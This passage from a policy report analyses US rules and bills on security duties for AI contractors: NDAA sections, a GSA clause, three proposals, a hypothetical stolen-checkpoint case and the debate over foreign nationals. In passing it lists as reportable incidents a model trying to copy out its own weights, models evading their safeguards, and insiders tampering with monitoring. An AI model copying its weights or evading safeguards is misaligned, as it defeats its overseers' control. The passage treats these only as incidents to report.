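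An agency that uses several models still depends on a single company if that company hosts them all. An administrator at the host could disable Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini at once, and a dispute between the agency and the host would affect every model. The agency would be safer with at least one model on another company's cloud or on its own machines.

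## New and proposed duties for AI contractors

An agency can negotiate for a second model, a copy of the logs or control over updates, but it has to do so with each supplier separately, and outsiders rarely learn what terms it gets. Congress has started to write general duties instead. The law in force mostly requires the Pentagon to make rules for contractors, and the bills that would go further had not become law as of December 2026.

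### What the fiscal 2026 defence act requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and spending limits for the American military each year. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, includes section 1513 on physical security and cybersecurity in buying AI. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon must work with industry and universities on a security framework that addresses insider threats, data poisoning and tampering by adversaries. It must then change its contract rules, "or take other similar action", so that the resulting practices apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI.

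That list of contractors could close much of the gap in the industrial security rule, because being on it doesn't seem to depend on access to classified information. A framework could cover an engineer who pretrains a commercial model on an unclassified cluster. But section 1513 leaves the Pentagon to decide what contractors must do about insiders. The Pentagon might require limits on copying weights and regular screening of everyone with access to them, or it might only recommend background checks.

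The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against slower AI development and deployment. Basumallik and colleagues expect it to favour speed, quoting a January 2026 strategy memo in which Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the newest models from several suppliers.

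The only deadline that Basumallik and colleagues list for section 1513 is 16 June 2026, when the Pentagon was due to update Congress on its progress. They list none for finishing the framework or changing the contract rules. Writing in July, they advised Congress to be persistent in reviewing the update. Even if the Pentagon reported honestly and on time, contractors' duties would not change until it acted on the framework.

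Other sections of the act concern the department's own use of AI. Section 1512 requires a policy for all AI used in the department, covering risks such as data poisoning and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1533 requires a common method for assessing models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the method is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems with it. By then, developers will probably have replaced most of the models in use today.

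A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. A tool that 40 analysts use to study one country's missiles therefore wouldn't count, although its document library could be among the department's most secret. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess such systems.

Section 6603 separately covers intelligence agencies' use of publicly available models in classified environments and requires policies on testing those models. The Congressional Research Service lists nine qualities that the tests should evaluate, including performance and lawfulness. Security against tampering isn't one of them, though an agency could reasonably treat it as part of safety or trustworthiness.

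### New terms for civilian purchases

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, moved faster than the Pentagon. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a new AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its ordinary regulations so it could act before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. Because the Pentagon has its own contract rules, the clause probably matters most to civilian agencies, though some military offices buy through GSA contracts.

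Under the clause, companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This resembles the need-to-know rule, but without the government vetting that comes with a clearance. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

The clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. An earlier draft had tied their duties to their roles. Bruce Andrews, an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Tying duties to data is sensible for protecting an agency's documents but does little to prevent sabotage. A labelling company whose employee poisons a commercial model may never see any government data, in which case the clause wouldn't bind it.

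The contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less restrained or less accurate. An unauthorised edit to a chatbot's standing instructions, like those at xAI in 2025, could qualify. This duty would not cover a theft of the model's weights, because theft doesn't change how the model works. Will's account mentions no separate duty to report thefts.

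The clause also defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used AI and reveals how the government works or what it is doing in private. Logs of employees' questions clearly fit this definition, and totals of storage or computing used might too. The government can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas an earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem.

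### Three proposals compared

In June 2026, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered an amendment to the House's version of the fiscal 2027 defence act (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would require the Pentagon to publish guidance on insider threats, but contractors would not have to follow it. The same month, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would require contractors to report security incidents. In October, Vincent reported that Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, had proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would also require regular disclosures about a company's security and the people with access to its models.

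| | Jackson amendment | S. 4656 | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors covered | Any that develop, maintain or operate Pentagon AI and have access to models or related infrastructure or information | Those that develop or provide a frontier model designated by the defence secretary | Those with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions |
| Duty to follow guidance | None | Report incidents as the contract requires | Disclose practices and report incidents |
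| People with access to weights | Guidance on vetting and access controls | No standing disclosure | Disclosure to the Pentagon |
| Stolen weights | No report | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Altered checkpoints, prompts or monitoring systems | No report | Report within 72 hours | Sabotage of models or data is reportable |
| Serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour | No report | Report within 7 days | Report within 7 days of finding the issue material |
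| Regular confirmation | None | Updates on reported incidents only | Certification at least every 90 days |
| First step after enactment | Guidance within 180 days | Clause in contracts signed from day 30; older ones amended by day 90 | Regulations within 180 days |

Jackson's amendment covers the most companies because it has no minimum contract value, and it clearly includes hosts and integrators. The Pentagon's guidance would have to identify the jobs, models and systems that need extra protection and discuss vetting, monitoring and audits. The first version would be due six months before the Pentagon had to finish assessing the risks, so it might be rather general. The Pentagon would update the guidance after the assessment and report to Congress by July 2028.

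Voluntary guidance could still help. A security manager could use it to argue for a bigger budget, and an agency could copy parts of it into a contract. But companies that already take insider risk seriously would benefit most, because careless ones could legally ignore it.

S. 4656 has the most detailed list of reportable incidents. It covers unauthorised changes to training data, document libraries, checkpoints, standing instructions, filters, tests and update systems. It also covers tampering with monitoring systems, which an insider might do to hide other activity. Theft of weights is reportable whether or not a foreign state is involved, and so is credible evidence of an attempt. The bill also lists a model's attempt to copy out its own weights.

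The bill still leaves some gaps. It would cover contracts for hosting and integration, but it defines the contractors that must report as companies that develop or provide a frontier model. A company that only runs another company's model might argue that it does neither. Someone who copies analysts' questions out of curiosity, without touching the weights or working for a foreign state, might not cause a reportable incident under the bill, though other rules protect classified data. The bill also lets the defence secretary add other kinds of reportable incident but sets no deadline for reporting them.

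The Banks–Gillibrand bill would give the Pentagon information before anything goes wrong. Companies would disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights and training, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards. Banks told Vincent that the Pentagon would gain "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". For example, an official could ask why 400 people at one company might be able to copy the weights when only 30 could at another.

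The $100 million threshold limits the burden on small companies but may exclude some important ones. A small integrator with a $5 million contract can have an administrator's account on a secret network. Large developers could also fall above or below the threshold depending on whether the Pentagon counts a contract's ceiling or its actual orders.

The list of people with access would show a foreign intelligence service whom to recruit or blackmail. The Pentagon could reduce this danger by collecting only job titles and headcounts, and leaving the names with the company until an investigator needs them. But the Pentagon would then find it harder to notice when someone moved from one supplier to another.

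S. 4656 might be harder to pass than the later Banks–Gillibrand bill, because it also restricts military uses of AI. It would forbid using AI to select nuclear targets, and would limit autonomous weapons and the analysis of Americans' data. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over similar issues. As Vincent describes it, the Banks–Gillibrand bill contains only reporting rules and voluntary guidance, which may be why it attracted a Republican sponsor.

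### The compromise text of December 2026

Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate both released versions of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 8 December. Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) called the House committee's text the final version. Whether or not that text is final, its provisions would bind nobody until both chambers passed the act and the president signed it.

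The research title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains one measure plainly about securing AI, Section 234, which would set up a trial of automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. Such tools generally look for sensitive data and check who can reach it, so the trial could help an agency find a document library with loose permissions. Section 216 would write the Pentagon's existing research security programme into permanent law.

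None of the three proposals appears in the titles on procurement and research, but their sponsors would have put them elsewhere. Jackson wrote the amendment for Title VIII. An earlier House draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in Title XV, on cyberspace. The proposals' absence from the research title is therefore no evidence that negotiators dropped them. Several of the draft's research measures survived, including one on protecting weapon systems from cyberattack.

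The draft's reporting programme would have tracked incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, from development to operation. The draft's summary gives no deadline for contractors. The draft would also have created a framework for quickly putting new models on the department's systems. The two measures could work together if the people approving a new model could see earlier incident reports about its developer.

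Division F of the compromise contains the intelligence agencies' own authorisation act. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved a version of the act in July that made AI and counterintelligence priorities. This doesn't show that the compromise contains a duty for AI contractors. A duty in Division F would be especially useful because both Senate bills would have contractors report to the Pentagon, which doesn't include the CIA.

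### A security guide from the NSA

Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly proposed the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, which ExecutiveGov describes in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Under the bill, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would write a guide to help AI companies protect advanced models from foreign theft, sabotage and spying. The guide would cover model weights, training environments and suppliers, and explain how to detect and recover from an intrusion.

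To write the guide, the NSA would interview experts, visit companies' facilities and review existing scales for AI security. It would report to the congressional intelligence committees 180 days after the bill became law and again a year later, with a public version each time. The bill covers models that match or beat human experts in fields such as hacking or biological weapons, or that can improve themselves. It would therefore protect a dangerous commercial model before any agency had bought it.

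Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act already directs the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Young–Kelly bill would mainly add detail about how the NSA should do this and what it must publish.

The NSA knows how foreign services recruit people, which most AI companies can learn only from occasional briefings or after a theft. But both measures focus on foreign states. An employee who copies a model for money, out of anger or for a political cause may exploit the same weak access controls, so companies should apply the guide to these insiders too. Neither measure would require companies to follow the advice, but the Pentagon could do so by citing the guide in the contract rules that section 1513 mandates.

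### One copied checkpoint under each rule

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a large developer copies a checkpoint of an unreleased model to a server not approved for weights. The developer has a $200 million Pentagon contract, but the engineer has no clearance and works on an unclassified cluster. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, monitoring software flags the copy. The engineer says it was for debugging, but there is no record of such a job. By 9 a.m. on Friday, investigators know that someone opened the file on another machine, but they can't tell whether the file left the company.

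The existing industrial security rule probably doesn't require the company to report anything, because the engineer isn't cleared and the system holds no secrets. Defence contracts commonly require companies to report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects controlled defence information, but an ordinary commercial checkpoint may not contain any. The GSA clause wouldn't require a report either, because the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

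Jackson's amendment would also leave the decision to the company. If the company had followed the Pentagon's guidance, it might have blocked the copy or caught it sooner, but it could still have investigated privately, accepted the engineer's explanation and told nobody.

Under S. 4656, the copy would probably count as unauthorised acquisition of weights. The duty covers any AI model the contractor develops, even one the Pentagon hadn't bought. The company would have 72 hours from "discovery" to report the incident. If discovery means the alert, the report is due at 9 a.m. on Friday. If the company can argue that it discovered an incident only when the debugging explanation was discredited, the report is due at 9 a.m. on Monday. If it treats the event as a failure of access controls, it may have seven days. The Pentagon's guidance would need to settle which deadline applies, because lawyers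 will tend to choose the latest one they can defend.

The company would describe what happened, which model was involved, how the copy was made and what it has done in response. The bill doesn't expressly require it to identify the engineer. The Pentagon would pass the report to at least six recipients, including the NSA's AI security centre and Cyber Command. DCSA isn't one of the named recipients, although it oversees contractors' insider-threat programmes. The defence secretary could and should add it, because DCSA may hold other information about the engineer if they once applied for a clearance.

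The bill would require the Pentagon to tell Congress within seven days, but it contains an easily fixed drafting mistake. It counts the seven days from a report under subsection (b), which concerns guidance, instead of subsection (c), which covers contractors' reports.

Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the Pentagon should already know that this engineer, or at least this kind of engineer, has access to weights. If the last disclosure didn't cover the engineer, the company also certified an incomplete disclosure as complete. The company would have to report a confirmed theft within 72 hours. Its duty to report an unexplained copy is less clear, but Vincent reports that the required information includes suspected material incidents and unauthorised access, so the company would probably have to disclose the copy in some form.

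Small changes to the example would change which duties apply. If the engineer had replaced the approved checkpoint with an altered one, S. 4656 would require a report within 72 hours even if no file had left the building. If the company's contract were worth $50 million, the Banks–Gillibrand bill wouldn't apply. If a cleared administrator at a host had copied the model from a secret network, the industrial security rule would require a report. The host's duty under S. 4656 would depend on whether the host "provides" the model.

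Companies will worry about false alarms. Suppose each of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements finds ten unexplained file copies a month, nearly all harmless. Reporting every one would produce 960 reports a year, and S. 4656 would require a notice to Congress about each. Officials would soon stop reading the reports carefully. A workable rule might let companies close a case within 72 hours if a second person confirms the explanation and nobody has moved the file again. It might also require them to keep the record for an inspector.

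A company might also hesitate to admit a mistake to a customer that can punish it. S. 4656 sends initial reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post held by Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's security case against Anthropic. The bill requires the Pentagon to protect trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities, but the reporting section doesn't stop officials from using a report to cancel a contract or call the company a supply-chain risk. Officials need some freedom to act on a serious failure, but they would probably hear about more failures if the law protected companies that reported promptly and had not been reckless.

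### The dispute over foreign nationals

The government generally keeps foreign nationals out of classified work, but the teams that build commercial models include many of them. Neither Jackson's amendment nor the reporting rules in S. 4656 set a citizenship requirement, and Vincent's account of the Banks–Gillibrand bill mentions none. But all three would draw attention to who works on the models. A company that has to explain its access list to the Pentagon every 90 days may find it easier to give fewer foreign nationals access.

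Supporters of restrictions have a reasonable security argument. Foreign governments can threaten an employee's relatives or offer the employee a career at home, and American investigators can check little of what a person did in China or Iran. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, took Google's AI secrets while building a business in China. Congress has already restricted foreign technical support for the Pentagon's clouds, and supporters could fairly argue that people who train the models should face at least as much scrutiny as people who repair the servers.

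The argument is much stronger for some jobs than for others. An engineer who can replace a checkpoint bound for an intelligence agency could do great damage, so the agency has good reason to want that person vetted. A researcher who studies how models do arithmetic, and has no access to full weights, poses a much smaller risk. A ban that covered both would exclude many low-risk people for each person with dangerous access.

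The Saudi defendant in a case about an audio recorder at OpenAI denies the charge, and the case adds little to either side of the argument until a court has heard it. Ding's conviction is better evidence for a citizenship rule, but such a rule would not have excluded Edward Snowden, Harold Martin or the Akhter brothers. A company that relied on one might also watch its American administrators less carefully.

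Opponents also worry about where excluded researchers would go. An engineer who loses a job in California still knows how to train a frontier model and could use that knowledge at a competitor abroad. The United States has lost an expert this way before. In 1950 it revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, because it suspected him of communist ties. He went to China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. Losing an AI researcher might not do as much harm, but a policy meant to keep techniques from a rival could lead researchers to take them there.

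Discrimination law limits what a company can do on its own. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also generally forbids them to prefer citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. Workers on temporary visas aren't protected against this preference for citizens, though Title VII still covers them.

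Because of the exception, the form of a new duty matters. A company that excluded permanent residents because of voluntary guidance, such as that in Jackson's amendment, could not easily claim that the government had required it. A contract clause that reserved a few named jobs for citizens would give the company a much better defence. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 for refusing to consider refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX cited export-control rules, but the department said they did not require this. The department dropped the case in 2025, but a future administration might bring a similar one.

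Requiring a security clearance for everybody who trains a model would have much the same effect as a ban on foreign citizens, and it would be expensive. Suppose 500 people train a developer's models and 300 of them are citizens. At DCSA's average of 243 days for a Top Secret case, the citizens would wait a combined total of about 200 years. If they couldn't work on models in the meantime and each cost the company $500,000 a year, the delay would cost about $100 million. Many could do other work or get interim clearances, so the cost would be lower. The 200 foreign citizens would have to stop working on the models, which could hurt the company more than the delay.

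The current rules don't allow this approach, because most of these employees don't work with classified information. It would also add to the backlog of top-secret clearance cases, which stood at 3,000 in March 2026. If eight suppliers each submitted 300 people for clearance, they would add 2,400 cases.

If only 20 of the 500 could copy or replace full weights, and 12 of those were citizens, the total waiting time would fall to about eight years and the cost to $4 million. The company could reassign the other eight or let them prepare changes that a vetted colleague must inspect and install. That colleague would need to understand the code, unlike some of Microsoft's digital escorts.

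For everyone else, a company can set the same conditions regardless of nationality. It can require employees to disclose outside jobs and investors. It can also check unexplained copies of weights and offer confidential help to anyone whose family comes under pressure. If Google had enforced a rule against secret second jobs in 2022, it might have discovered Ding's Chinese start-ups more than a year before his uploads led to their exposure. The rule would also apply to an American engineer with an undisclosed job at a competitor.
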